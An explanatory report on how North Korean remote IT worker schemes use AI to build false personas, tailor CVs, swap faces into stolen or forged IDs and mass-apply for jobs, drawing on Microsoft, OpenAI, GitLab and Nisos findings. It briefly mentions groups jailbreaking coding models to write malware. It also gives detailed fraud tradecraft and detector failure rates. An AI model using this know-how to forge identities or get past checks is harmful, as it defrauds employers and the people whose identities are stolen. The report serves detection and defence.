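# How North Korean groups use AI to get and keep remote IT jobs under false identities

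## What Microsoft reported and how the scheme works

North Korea's government earns foreign currency by placing software developers, whom officials and security firms call IT workers, in remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Most live in China, Russia or North Korea, and they give most of their pay to the state, which spends some of it on weapons. UN Security Council resolutions bar member states from giving North Koreans work permits without special approval, and required them to send home by December 2019 any North Koreans earning income on their territory. On 6 March 2026, Microsoft published "AI as tradecraft", a report on how two North Korean groups, which it calls Jasper Sleet and Coral Sleet, use AI to get and keep these jobs and to build malicious software.

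### The report of March 2026

Microsoft Threat Intelligence, which tracks hackers and fraudsters for the company, wrote the report. The researchers' main claim is that AI is a "force multiplier" that reduces the labour in each step, while human operators still choose the targets and decide what to deploy. Most of the misuse they had seen involved generative tools, above all large language models (the AI systems behind ChatGPT and Claude), which produce text or code in response to written instructions.

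Microsoft reported that Jasper Sleet used AI throughout the scheme, including to generate lists of plausible names, tailor CVs to job adverts, doctor photographs, disguise voices in interviews and reply to colleagues. Coral Sleet's uses were more technical. The group wrote malware with AI coding tools, sometimes after a jailbreak, which is an attempt to make a model produce what its safeguards should refuse. It also used agentic AI, which plans and carries out a series of steps without a human instruction for each, to help build fake company websites and test its malware. The researchers had not seen any group use agentic AI on a large scale, which they attributed mostly to its unreliability.

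Microsoft's evidence consists of observations and examples, including two CVs for different people with the same face on them and a fragment of malware that marks success and failure with green ticks and red crosses. The report also includes sample prompts, such as a request for 100 Greek names, but Microsoft presented these as illustrations of what an operator might type, not as intercepted messages. The report contains almost no counts. Microsoft had disrupted "thousands" of accounts tied to fraudulent IT workers, but it didn't say how many of them had used AI, how often AI-written applications succeeded, or how workers fared without AI. The report is therefore good evidence that the groups use these tools for these purposes, but it gives little indication of how much the tools have changed the results.

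Five days after publication, two Microsoft analysts discussed the findings on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *AI as Tradecraft* (2026). The host asked Greg Schlomer, who studies North Korean groups, whether the past two months looked materially different from two years earlier. Schlomer was cautious about the IT workers. "I think we're just at the start of it," he said, but he expected to say yes in six months. His colleague, named only as Vlad H, was more definite about Coral Sleet, which he had watched speed up and try new methods over roughly half a year.

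Press coverage brought Microsoft's findings to more readers but added no independent observations. CyberScoop's *Microsoft warns North Korean threat groups are scaling up fake worker schemes* reports that North Korean groups use AI to gain higher privileges inside a company's network and to find records worth stealing, but Microsoft attributed those uses to "threat actors" in general and did not name a North Korean group in that part of its report.

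### Who the groups are, and how anyone knows

Microsoft names the groups it tracks after weather. "Sleet" means North Korea, and the first word identifies the specific group. When the origin of a cluster of activity is still uncertain, Microsoft temporarily names it "Storm" plus a number, then replaces that name once its analysis meets its criteria for high confidence. Jasper Sleet was formerly Storm-0287. Coral Sleet was formerly Storm-1877 and still had that label in June 2025, when Microsoft published *Jasper Sleet*, an earlier and more detailed account of the IT workers.

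Jasper Sleet is a label for the activity of the whole remote IT worker programme. On the podcast, Schlomer estimated that the programme has thousands of operators, working in decentralised cells that use different tools. Coral Sleet is a narrower, money-seeking group that Microsoft has tracked for about three years. It approaches victims with job offers and interviews, and its malware includes the OtterCookie family.

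Other companies use different names for these groups because each company sees its own customers' machines and decides for itself which evidence belongs to one group. Two companies can draw the boundaries differently without either being wrong. Microsoft and its competitor CrowdStrike began publishing a joint table of matching names in 2025. The North Korean example in Security Boulevard's *Microsoft, CrowdStrike Partner to Bring Clarity to Threat Actor Identities* (2025) is Onyx Sleet, which CrowdStrike calls Silent Chollima. The names often don't match one to one. In Microsoft's list, CrowdStrike's name Labyrinth Chollima appears beside four separate Sleets, while Jasper Sleet and Coral Sleet have only their old Storm numbers beside them.

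Famous Chollima, the name readers will see most often in other firms' reports on this subject, has no official equivalent in Microsoft's naming system. CrowdStrike has used it for both fake employees and malware attacks on job seekers, which Microsoft divides between Jasper Sleet and Coral Sleet. Palo Alto Networks, another security company, uses a division closer to Microsoft's, with Wagemole for North Koreans who apply for jobs and Contagious Interview for those who pose as recruiters and infect applicants' computers. Because the companies' categories overlap but don't match exactly, a count of Famous Chollima incidents, for example, can't serve as a count of Jasper Sleet hires.

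The evidence that North Korea is behind the activity is partly technical. Microsoft's software flags accounts that combine several weak signs, such as impossible travel (sign-ins to one account from places too far apart for one person to have travelled between them in the time), and an analyst then reviews the flagged accounts. Other evidence comes from the workers' carelessness. In October 2024, Microsoft found a publicly accessible online file store containing photographs of suspected workers, their CVs and email accounts, guides to identity theft, and a sheet that tracked their work and pay.

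The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) is a group of eleven governments, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, that reports on breaches of UN sanctions now that the UN's expert panel no longer exists. In *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) (DPRK is North Korea's official abbreviation), the MSMT traced nearly all the IT worker teams it identified to bodies under UN sanctions, including the defence ministry, the atomic energy ministry and the Munitions Industry Department. The 313 General Bureau, an office of the Munitions Industry Department, runs the most IT worker companies.

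SC Media's *North Korea’s IT worker scheme funds Russia’s war effort, report finds* (2026) reports that the security firm DTEX traced $1.97 million in payments over three months through Korea Ryonbong General Corp, a sanctioned defence company, and that leaked records from a North Korean payment server supported the finding.

Together, this is strong evidence that the programme exists and that the state runs it, but narrower claims are less certain. Microsoft warned that a worker who matches its warning signs is not necessarily North Korean, and wrote only that Jasper Sleet's workers "likely" answer to one leadership structure. MSMT lists the affiliation of Contagious Interview as unconfirmed. For many of MSMT's most specific statements, the footnotes cite only information from a participating government, which outsiders cannot check. *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025),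 an independent review published by 38 North, criticises the monitors for mentioning that hackers and IT workers sometimes cooperate without explaining whether they do so by plan or by chance.

Subcontracting and AI have recently made attribution harder. North Korean IT workers now hire freelancers in countries such as Pakistan, India and Nigeria to do some of the work. The FBI acknowledged in a public notice of 13 October, *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026), that this can hide North Korea's part from the victim. Analysts used to recognise some malware authors by their coding habits, but Vlad H argued on the podcast that code written by a model carries no such habits.

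### The scheme before AI

Microsoft has tracked the IT workers since at least early 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT was released. The basic steps of the scheme were in place by then, and the workers have since added AI to them.

The worker first needs a persona, a false identity with a name, work history, documents, photograph and online accounts. The name, date of birth and national identity number usually belong to a real person. Some workers steal these details, and others rent them from someone who knows about the arrangement. The worker then uses the identity to set up an email address, a LinkedIn profile and a page of sample work on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The persona's claimed location matches the job's, so an application to an American company appears to come from an American.

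Next the worker applies, often through a staffing agency, which Microsoft considers the easiest way in. Workers also use freelance marketplaces. They rehearse for interviews from scripts that include a reason they must work from home.

The worker then faces identity checks and usually needs a facilitator, a person outside the team who is paid to help. A facilitator may open a bank account, buy a phone number, or use forged or stolen documents to help the persona pass an online background check. Some appear on camera or in person in place of the worker. Microsoft found advertisements that presented this role as a partnership with a job candidate in a competitive market, so a facilitator may not know at first who the candidate is.

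Once hired, the worker asks the company to send its laptop to the facilitator's address. The facilitator keeps it in a laptop farm, a home or office where employers' computers stay switched on and online so that workers abroad can control them. To the employer's systems, the computer appears to be where the employee claims to live. The facilitator installs remote-access software of the kind that IT helpdesks use, or attaches a KVM-over-IP (keyboard, video and mouse) device, a small piece of hardware that lets someone far away see the screen and operate the machine. Workers generally also use a virtual private network (VPN) to hide the location of their own connection. Some facilitators forward the laptop abroad instead of keeping it.

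The worker then does the job, often well. Some companies that Microsoft dealt with had considered these workers among their most talented employees. The salary goes into an account that the facilitator controls or that is in the persona's name, then moves towards North Korea through other accounts, payment services or cryptocurrency. MSMT found that teams in China borrow Chinese citizens' bank accounts for this purpose.

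### Christina Chapman's laptop farm

The best-documented American example ran from October 2020 to October 2023 in the home of Christina Marie Chapman in Litchfield Park, Arizona. According to the Justice Department's *Arizona Woman Pleads Guilty in Fraud Scheme*, she and IT workers overseas took the identities of US nationals, used them to apply for remote jobs, often through staffing firms, and sent false documents to the Department of Homeland Security. They gave the department false information more than 100 times.

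Chapman kept the employers' computers at home, with notes showing which company and stolen identity went with each. Agents seized more than 90 laptops when they searched the house in October 2023. She had also shipped 49 laptops and other devices abroad, several of them to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. These details come from *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025), the announcement of her sentence by the IRS, the US tax agency, which investigated the case with the FBI. Chapman received the wages by direct deposit or as payroll cheques, which she forged in the names of the stolen identities, and passed the money on to people overseas. Much of the income was recorded for tax under the real people's names, which created false tax liabilities for more than 70 Americans.

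The workers got jobs at 309 US companies, including a major television network, an aerospace manufacturer, a carmaker and a Silicon Valley technology company. Their attempts to get jobs at two government agencies mostly failed. They earned more than $17.1 million in total. At sentencing, prosecutors counted 68 stolen identities, so on average each persona worked for four or five companies and brought in about $250,000 during the scheme. Neither announcement mentions AI.

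Chapman pleaded guilty in February 2025 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and conspiracy to launder money. On 24 July Judge Randolph Moss sentenced her to 102 months in prison. He also ordered her to forfeit $284,555.92 that was due to go to the North Koreans and to pay a judgment of $176,850. If the second sum is what she made from the scheme, she received about one per cent of what the workers earned. Fortune (2025) reported shortly before the sentencing that she claimed to have helped the North Koreans unwittingly. The forged cheques make it hard to believe that she saw nothing wrong, but she could have known that the identities were false without knowing which country the workers served.

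A farm of 90 laptops would be unusual today. The FBI reported in October 2026 that workers now use more farms with fewer machines in each, so that they lose less in a single raid.

### How many workers, and how much money

Public estimates of the workforce vary by a factor of several. MSMT set its own figures beside two earlier ones.

| Date | Who made the estimate | Workers abroad | Workers in North Korea |
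| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | One MSMT government | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 2023 | UN Panel of Experts | 3,000 to 10,000 | – |
| Early 2025 | MSMT | 1,000 to 2,000 | 450 to 1,200 |

These rows are too uncertain to show a decline. The monitors called their count conservative, cited the spread as a sign of how hard counting is, and reported that North Korea was sending out more teams, but to fewer countries. China has sent groups of workers home, and more of the work now takes place inside North Korea. The FBI describes "thousands" of workers in dozens of teams, which is consistent with every row.

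Microsoft's 2025 account cited a US government finding that more than 300 American companies had unknowingly employed these workers between 2020 and 2022, and that the workers had also tried to get jobs at two government agencies. This looks very much like the Chapman case, so adding her 309 companies to Microsoft's 300 would probably count the same ones twice.

MSMT is again the most cited source for revenue. It put the programme's 2024 earnings at $350 million to $800 million, slightly less than the year before. Fortune reported that earlier UN estimates went up to $600 million a year. MSMT's footnote for its range cites only information from a participating government, so the method is not public, but readers can roughly check the range against MSMT's other figures. It put average earnings at about $10,000 a month for a worker abroad and perhaps the same for one in North Korea. At that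 rate, its headcount of 1,450 to 3,200 workers would earn $174 million to $384 million a year, and only the upper end of that overlaps the bottom of MSMT's range. North Korea would need about 6,700 workers to earn $800 million.

Several things could explain the gap. The headcount may be too low, as the people who produced it partly concede. The estimate of average pay may also be too low: one manager in Russia set his workers monthly targets of $3,500 to $100,000, and a few very high earners would raise the total considerably. Some of the money may come from theft or extortion rather than wages. The upper figure may still be right, but it has less visible support than the lower one.

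The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*, of 12 March 2026, nevertheless gives only the upper figure, "nearly $800 million in 2024". The law firm Baker McKenzie repeated that number when it summarised a joint alert about IT workers issued on 31 July 2026. The eleven governments that issued the alert are also the eleven members of MSMT, so agreement among these documents is not independent confirmation.

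MSMT describes its method in general terms. It combines governments' intelligence with company research and published material, and checks these sources against each other. For *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), a later report on North Korean labourers of all kinds, the team also gave 35 countries advance notice of what it would publish about them and a chance to respond. It acknowledged that it could not verify every media report it used for that report, but said it had high confidence in its findings.

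The workers hand over most of what they earn. The FBI estimates that the North Korean government receives 85 to 90 per cent, but does not explain how it reached that figure. MSMT cites one member government's account, in which workers owe half of their income to the organisation that runs their team and typically at least another 5 to 10 per cent to the government. By that account, superiors and partners take further cuts, and workers may keep as little as 5 to 10 per cent. The two accounts are closer if the organisations that run the teams, mostly ministries, military bureaus and party offices, count as part of the state. At the FBI's rate, roughly $15 million of the $17.1 million in the Chapman case would have gone to the North Korean government.

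## Making false identities and documents

Different people and systems check different parts of a false identity. A recruiter reads the name and CV and looks at the profile photograph. A background-check company compares the name, date of birth and identity number with official records, and a website may require a picture of a passport. AI can now make most of what a person will look at, but it can't add anyone to a government's records, so the workers still steal, rent or buy the identity details that someone might look up.

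### Stolen, rented and invented people

A stolen identity is the most likely kind to pass a records check because the person exists. In February 2026, GitLab, which hosts code for software teams and can see some of what the workers store on its servers, described an operator who ran at least 21 personas between 2021 and early 2025. The personas used stolen or shared identities from the United States, Canada, Ukraine, Estonia and Macedonia. The operator kept a folder for each persona with identity documents, a CV, signatures and payment card details. The same files included personnel records for almost 8,000 employees of a large American hospitality company. GitLab could not find those records in circulation anywhere else and suspected either a break-in or a one-off sale.

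Other workers borrow an identity with the owner's agreement. One worker in Moscow used the identity of a helper in Hong Kong, who also gave the worker remote access to a device. The manager of a cell in Beijing listed two to four outside contacts for each member, in 19 countries overall. GitLab believes some were paid facilitators and others may have helped unknowingly or been victims of identity theft. The cell kept samples of its personas' writing and notes on the facilitators' temperaments so that members could take over one another's projects.

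Workers can invent as many entirely fictional people as they want at almost no cost, but no official record will match them. Buying an account that already has a history can partly make up for this. Group-IB, a cybersecurity company, followed up GitLab's leads in 2026. It found that a contact tied to one group of personas had tried to buy verified accounts on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, in 2021. A note in that group's files also said that one persona's account came from a broker, although Group-IB could not confirm the sale.

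### Names and life stories

Microsoft reported that Jasper Sleet asks AI tools for names that suit a particular culture and for matching email address formats. Lists of Greek names, for example, were already easy to find, so AI mostly saves time here. Inventing a life story takes more work, because the persona's university, home address and past employers have to fit the job advert and one another, and the worker has to be able to talk about them.

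*The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations* (McKenzie, 2026) gives the closest view of that work, following a new recruit through her first three weeks in a North Korean cell. McKenzie used social engineering (deceiving people rather than breaking into their machines) to get invited to two workspaces on Slack, an office messaging service. McKenzie reports doing this without hacking, using anyone's passwords or taking part in the fraud. The cell kept one workspace for its own members and shared the other, which held more than 190,000 messages, with an American staffing agency that McKenzie believes is a front for the cell. A member list posted in August 2026 placed nine active operatives in the Chinese cities of Shenyang and Dalian.

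The recruit, who went by Jasmine, had no technical skills and had never been to a job interview. The cell wanted her for her spoken English. It divides its members into callers, who attend interviews and client meetings, and developers, who do the technical work. Within days she had a persona, a quota of accounts to build over two to three weeks, and an interview with a client's chief executive. Each persona is therefore shared between a caller, who provides the face and voice, and a developer, who writes the code.

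She and her colleagues worked from a shared workbook of about 1,200 identities, sorted into eight tabs by country. All were women born between 1995 and 1998. Hundreds of rows had birthdays but no names yet, so the total is a better guide to the cell's plans than to its working accounts. Even so, it comes to more than 130 identities for each active member. A ninth tab held the details of three real American women, including their identification numbers, addresses, bank accounts and credit scores.

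The cell generated employment histories with a fixed AI prompt that included the rule "No U.S. companies". According to McKenzie, the reason is that a North American employer would struggle to check a career spent entirely abroad. The rule would work for the foreign personas in the workbook, but it suits the three stolen American identities badly, because an American of about thirty who has never worked for an American company would raise questions. The cell used several ChatGPT conversations to write the rest of the biography, including the university, the home address and a five-minute introduction for interviews. Members posted the results in the team's channel as they wrote the CVs.

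Accounts still got banned, and members had to keep rebuilding them. They called the attitude this required "injogogi spirit", after a dish of pressed soybean residue that North Koreans ate during the famine. Their use of the term, which nobody in the channel needed translated, is one of the better signs in this account of the group that the operatives were North Korean, although the member list described them as Chinese, Japanese and Russian.

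This account comes from one researcher, McKenzie, who published screenshots but withheld some identifying details for privacy, which makes the findings harder for others to check. Parts of it fit with other evidence. MSMT also reports teams in north-eastern China, and Group-IB found ChatGPT prompts in the files of a different set of personas, whose operators had used them to make replies to employers sound more natural. McKenzie is the only source for the 1,200 identities and the rule about American companies.

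### Photographs

In October 2024, Microsoft found a public file store containing photographs of the workers, some of them altered with AI. The store also held other material for running personas: accounts for LinkedIn, GitHub, Upwork and Telegram, details of rented servers, instructions for bidding on freelance work, and records of what looked like payments to facilitators.

Microsoft concluded from these files that the workers photograph themselves and use an AI app called Faceswap to put their faces into stolen identity and employment documents. According to Microsoft, they also use AI to place themselves in more professional settings for CVs and profiles. One pair of images shows the same man outdoors and then in an office building.

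Despite the apparent risk, a worker has a practical reason to use a real face instead of one invented by AI. An employer will probably want to see the new hire on video, and the person on the call has to resemble the photograph. An invented face is useful only if the worker can match it during the call with face-swapping software, or never has to appear on video.

The original photos can reveal a worker's location. The Moscow worker took self-portraits on 18 April 2025, ran them through several AI headshot services and stored both versions on GitLab. The unaltered files contained location data that pointed to the Yakimanka district in central Moscow. GitLab cautioned that the coordinates probably came from nearby Wi-Fi networks and might be less exact than satellite positioning, but the worker also often connected from Russian IP addresses.

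### Passports and driving licences

Much of the forgery GitLab found needed no AI. The operator with 21 personas used Photoshop to put a photograph into stolen documents for five of eight American identities and left the other details as they were. These forgeries included Florida and Texas driving licences and US passports. The operator also had editable templates for documents from nine other countries. Some of these templates were on sale online, and GitLab thinks the operator bought them.

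A separate team, active mainly from late 2024 to mid-2025, made false passports with headshots of people who did not exist. It created the headshots by collecting pictures from social media and AI image generators and blending the faces on an ordinary face-swap website. It then placed them in passports from VerifTools, an illegal document service that US authorities disrupted in August 2025. Because the team had not paid, the passports came with watermarks, which it removed with an automated Photoshop routine. It submitted the finished passports to professional networking sites to get its accounts verified.

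GitLab could measure the results because the team accidentally uploaded a copy of its database in September 2024, and the key to the encrypted parts was in code it had stored on the same site. The database listed 135 invented people, supposedly from eleven countries, most often Serbia. Just over 40 per cent of identity verification attempts had succeeded. That figure covers online accounts and doesn't show how often an employer would accept such a passport. The success rate was probably good enough for the team, since a failed attempt meant losing only one invented person.

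People can also buy AI-generated identity documents without using AI themselves. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, C and Ramachandra, 2026), a survey of research on forged identity documents, cites OnlyFake, an underground site that charged about $15 for a realistic passport or driving licence. Its operator pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000 AI-generated documents.

A single small team can use all of these sources. *Smile, You're on Camera. Part 2*, published in August 2026, describes how the security researchers Eldritch and García set up a fake cryptocurrency start-up, hired three suspected North Korean workers and asked them for identification. One sent a valid social security number and a Texas licence that the researchers judged to be fake. Another claimed to live in Texas but sent a California licence. Metadata showed that someone had processed the image with Google's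 Gemini, and it carried SynthID, Google's hidden watermark for AI-made images. The third sent a genuine iPhone photograph of a New York licence in someone else's name. The researchers guessed that the licence's owner had taken the photograph for an identity check and that it had later leaked. A fourth candidate wouldn't show any photo identification until after the first month's pay.

### How checkers detect forged documents

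Most detection methods look for traces of how someone made the image. A photograph of a screen shows ripple patterns, and a printed copy shows the printer's dots. If a forger pastes in a portrait or a line of text, the edges may be too sharp, the font slightly wrong, or the grain different from the surrounding image. Software can also compare the fields with each other and with the official layout, since the name, birth date and document number have to fit together.

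How much of this evidence remains depends on how the document is submitted. Das and colleagues distinguish a presentation attack, in which someone holds a forged card up to a camera, from an injection attack, in which someone supplies a digital image directly. The camera records paper texture, reflections and printing flaws. An uploaded file may never have existed as a physical object, so methods that rely on those signs have little to examine. An employer that lets new staff email a picture of their licence therefore has less evidence to check. The electronic chip in a passport offers much stronger proof because a chip reader can verify it cryptographically, but many remote checks cannot read it.

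Face swaps are especially hard to detect. In a 2025 competition called DeepID, 26 teams tried to detect altered identity documents, partly using a private collection of 20,000 real documents. Das and colleagues report that existing general-purpose detectors had average error rates of about 24 to 31 per cent on altered text and 37 to 58 per cent on swapped faces. Random guessing would give 50 per cent. Face-swapping tools blur the join between the new face and the old picture, which removes the edges that detectors look for. The competitors' own systems did better, but none could reliably handle small text changes blended into the background.

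The survey also includes a new experiment, in which researchers made 140 false identity cards with generative editing tools, printed them on plastic and photographed each with four devices, producing 560 images. They added 136 images of genuine documents and tested nine publicly available models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. At their default settings, the models accepted 24 to 37 per cent of the forged images. When the researchers adjusted each model so that it accepted only 1 per cent of the forged images, every model rejected more than 70 per cent of the genuine documents.

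The default settings would also cause trouble, because most applicants are honest. GPT-5 missed 37 per cent of the forgeries and wrongly rejected about 6 per cent of the genuine documents. If ten out of 1,000 applicants sent forged documents, the model would, at those rates, catch six of them, miss four and wrongly reject 58 honest applicants.

These figures are a reason not to rely on such models alone, but they don't measure what a commercial checking service can do. The forged images were repeated pictures of the same 140 cards, and newer general-purpose models may perform better. Das and colleagues also note that systems trained on large private collections have clearly outperformed those trained on public data.

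Two other clues, garbled text and hidden watermarks, are of limited help against IT workers. AI image editors often garble some scripts. In 200 trials, they reproduced the characters correctly in 98 per cent of English fields, but only 12 per cent of Chinese and 6 per cent of Bengali ones. The workers seem to value American identities most, and those documents are in English. Hidden watermarks made the Gemini licence easy to detect, but Das and colleagues warn that such marks can disappear when someone edits a file or converts it to another format. Neither these clues nor any search for signs of editing would have flagged the leaked New York licence, because the photograph was real. An employer could discover that fraud only by comparing the document with the person who sent it.

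### Why mass production leaves traces

Checking one document at a time also misses similarities between documents, such as forged cards that may look fine individually but share a template. Das and colleagues describe a study by Li and colleagues, who sorted 20,448 Canadian identity documents by visual similarity without first showing the software what a forgery looked like. The resulting groups contained 276 cases of fraud, 222 of which existing detectors had missed.

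The workers also reuse material across personas. Microsoft found one AI-made photograph on several of them, with slight variations, and noted that workers often reuse the same name and profile instead of making a new one for each job. Group-IB followed a GitHub account that advertised a developer from Buenos Aires in October 2023 and, by May 2024, a Texan with a different name and much the same skills. A related profile listed identical or nearly identical projects, and its CV and portfolio gave different names for its owner. Another persona was based in Serbia on some pages and in the Philippines on others, with a different phone number for each country. Group-IB concluded that the operators kept a common stock of projects and CVs and changed the biographical details.

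AI lets a team write new text for each persona with little effort, but the team has a limited number of faces, phone numbers and finished software projects to share among its personas. GitLab found personas exchanging reviews and testimonials, which makes each look more established but also links them, which could help a website that identifies one find the others.

A single employer may never notice that a false identity is being reused, because it could have received just one application, with nothing to compare it to. Recorded Future's *PurpleDelta's Fraudulent Employment Operations* links at least 22 invented personas to applications at more than 1,100 companies, or about 50 for each persona. Websites that host thousands of profiles and investigators who collect cases from many employers are much better placed to notice the reuse.

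Some workers avoid the problem by making fewer personas. The worker in Moscow developed a small number in detail. Their notes record a job at a small American technology agency in mid-2025, followed by contracts with five other organisations.

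## Applying for jobs in bulk

Most applications fail, so the workers send many. One cell of 22 operatives submitted almost 167,000 applications in about nine months, according to Nisos (2026), an American company that investigates employment fraud. Language models suit this stage because an application is almost entirely text, and a bad one leads to nothing worse than a rejection.

### From advert to application

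An advert for a programming job usually lists the languages, tools and experience the employer wants. The worker gives a language model the advert and the persona's details, and the model writes a CV that claims to meet most of the requirements, often in the advert's own words. It also writes a cover letter and answers any questions on the form. Matching the advert closely helps because recruiters, and the software many of them use to sort applications, look for those words. A worker could do the same by hand, but it would be slower, and someone with weak English would do it badly.

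Group-IB found that operators also publish a portfolio and code projects as the persona's past work before preparing answers for each application. An employer may therefore receive a CV written that morning that links to projects shared by several personas.

The worker has to keep track of each application after sending it. A recruiter may call weeks later with questions about a CV that exists in dozens of versions, and whoever answers has to know which one the recruiter is reading.

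Tailoring can also give an applicant away. In June 2025, a supposed AI architect from Florida applied to Nisos with a CV that followed the company's advert almost word for word. The CV listed tools that did not yet exist when the applicant claimed to have used them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms*. Nisos also found another CV with the same name and university and similar employers, but a different home town. A model that writes each CV from a new advert will tend to produce such contradictions unless someone compares the versions.

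### What OpenAI saw in 2025

OpenAI can see what users ask ChatGPT for, and its reports are the main early record of this work. Its case study *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (February 2025) covers dozens of accounts that the company had banned. The users had generated CVs, cover letters and online profiles for invented applicants, often tailored to a particular job advert. They had also invented other people to give the applicants references and recommend them for jobs. OpenAI found some of this material on LinkedIn but could see little of where else the users put it.

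Four months later, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described attempts to automate the work. The users in the February study had generated their personas manually. Some of the newer users ran scripts in a loop, combining job descriptions, skill templates and persona profiles to produce CVs with consistent employment histories, education and references. They also asked how to build tools for managing and tracking applications. OpenAI described "some degree" of automation, which is good evidence that people were trying to mass-produce CVs but doesn't show how well the process worked.

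The June accounts seemed to belong to two kinds of user. Core operators worked on the automation and wrote what looked like job adverts for contractors in different parts of the world. The probable contractors used ChatGPT to complete applications and write messages asking the core operators about their pay and which personas to use. Some signs suggested that people in Africa were posing as the applicants. Flare's *Code Names, Fake Personas, and Iranian Recruits*, a later study by a security company, also found North Korean teams outsourcing the work of getting hired by American, Canadian and Western European firms.

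OpenAI said in both case studies that it could not determine the users' location or nationality. It linked them to North Korea because they behaved like the workers that Microsoft, Google and others had already described. It also said that it couldn't assess whether the applications had succeeded, since it saw only the work that passed through its models.

Other companies have repeated these findings with less caution. CrowdStrike's *2025 Threat Hunting Report* (2025) cites OpenAI as evidence that Famous Chollima used OpenAI's models for coding tests and interview preparation, but omits OpenAI's doubt about who the users were. For AI-written CVs and cover letters, CrowdStrike relies on OpenAI and Google rather than its own cases. It acknowledges that some technical details "remain speculative". A claim that appears in all three companies' reports therefore rests on fewer than three independent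 observations.

Because the workers used a commercial service, OpenAI could see from their requests how they handled each stage of the scheme. The company shared what it learned with other firms and the authorities.

### The cell that Nisos studied

Nisos' *People, Process, Personas*, released in June 2026, shows what happened to applications after the workers sent them. Nisos worked with law enforcement and, rather than reject the false AI architect, used the applicant for about four months as an unwitting source on the rest of the cell. The members talked on a server on Discord, a chat service, and recorded their results on an online dashboard. Nisos cites private messages from the server, so it evidently saw some of the conversations. The report's figures begin in December 2024, half a year before the application that started the investigation, so they must come at least partly from the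 cell's own records, most likely the dashboard.

An administrator ran the cell and oversaw an administrative manager, several team leads and up to 22 operatives. Each operative managed one to four personas. The team leads decided which jobs to pursue or avoid, and pushed the operatives to apply in bulk using CV generators. More than 70 per cent of the positions were in software engineering, development or data. The cell avoided cybersecurity jobs because colleagues there might have noticed something wrong, so applying to a company of investigators was a strange mistake. Members called one another by three-letter initials and wrote only in English so that their own language wouldn't identify them.

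The cell bought identity details and accounts from brokers, including one on Telegram, for $20 to $200 an item. It checked the details with public lookup services before building personas from them. The personas then acted as one another's referees, which OpenAI had also seen its users preparing to do. The cell had also set up a website for a fictitious former employer, but Nisos found no sign that anyone had used it. The operatives used fraud to obtain state driving licences, which were probably real, and altered the photographs to match whoever would attend the interview or drug test.

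AI helped with interviews as well as CVs. Nisos' *Inside a DPRK Employment Fraud Operation* describes operatives who displayed ChatGPT's answers transparently over the video call, so they could read them while appearing to look at the interviewer. They also practised their accents with training apps, and kept detailed calendars because interviews for different personas overlapped.

Other parts of the process, such as drug tests, required someone in the United States. The cell called its American facilitators "natives" and found them on Reddit, Discord and adult webcam sites, often choosing people in financial trouble. The facilitators ran the laptop farms, and some attended interviews or completed the paperwork for a new job. The cell offered them half of the salary, or $300 for taking a drug test, and generally paid in cryptocurrency.

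Once an employer had hired a persona, the cell divided the work in one of three ways:

- A facilitator posed as the employee while the operative did the work, and the two probably split the pay equally.
- The operative both posed as the employee and did the work, which left the most money for the cell.
- The operative posed as the employee but paid an outsider, whom the cell called a "bidder", to do the work. This let an operative take on more jobs than one person could do.

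Nisos has high confidence that the cell worked for North Korea. Its reasons include the cell's use of Astrill (a VPN service that North Korean workers favour), KVM-over-IP devices on the employers' laptops, payment in cryptocurrency, and requests to send equipment to addresses that didn't match the personas' homes. Other fraudsters could use any of these methods, so the conclusion depends on the combination. Nisos has only moderate confidence that some members worked together at Taraksan in North Korea, based on at least three operatives mentioning "Tarak" in private messages.

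### 2,196 applications for each offer

The cell's results between December 2024 and September 2025 were as follows.

| | Whole cell | Average per operative | Number for each offer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applications | 166,893 | 7,586 | 2,196 |
| Interviews | 21,645 | 984 | 285 |
| Offers | 76 | 3.5 | 1 |

The cell got about 13 interviews for every 100 applications. Nisos says 0.35 per cent of applications led to offers, but that is the share of interviews that did. For applications, the share is about 0.046 per cent, or one in 2,196. Nisos also puts the number of applications at "more than 170,000" in some places and at least 166,893 in others. The larger number would mean about 2,240 applications for each offer, so the discrepancy hardly matters.

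The number of interviews is harder to believe. If operatives worked five days a week for nine months, each would have averaged 39 applications and five interviews a day. Facilitators took some of those interviews, and the total may include short screening calls. Operatives whose managers judged them by the dashboard may also have exaggerated their numbers.

Many employers interview a candidate several times for one job, so the 13 interviews per 100 applications may have come from fewer than 13 employers. If a typical employer held three rounds, only about four in every 100 applications led to any interview, and the cell received an offer from roughly one in 95 of the employers that interviewed it. That is still a low success rate, but it is three times as high as one offer per 285 interviews.

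With one to four personas for each operative, the cell had between 22 and 88 personas, and each one applied for between 1,900 and 7,600 jobs. The personas that Recorded Future traced applied to an average of about 50 companies each. Part of the difference is probably because Recorded Future had to find the applications from outside, while Nisos apparently had the cell's own totals.

These figures show that a small team can apply for jobs on an enormous scale, but they are much weaker evidence of what AI contributed. An operative who had five half-hour interviews and did no work for an employer would have about five and a half hours left in an eight-hour day, or eight to nine minutes for each of 39 applications. Few people could consistently write a careful, individual CV and cover letter that quickly in a second language, but anyone can send the same CV to 39 employers a day without AI. The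 cell's tools probably made it possible to tailor applications at that volume, though it remains unclear whether the tailoring brought in more interviews.

Measuring how much the tools helped would take a comparison that Nisos doesn't provide, such as the same cell's results before it had them, or the results of a similar team working without them. Even a before-and-after comparison could mislead, because demand for remote programmers changes from year to year and employers have become more wary of fake applicants. Honest applicants also use the same models, and if every CV repeats the advert, a close match presumably gives nobody much of an advantage.

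Workers who used Chapman's house got jobs at 309 companies in three years, or between eight and nine a month, and more than two of those years came before the release of ChatGPT. The cell that Nisos studied received about eight offers a month. These similar totals don't show that AI made no difference, because Chapman may have served far more than 22 workers, and nobody has published the number of applications behind those 309 jobs.

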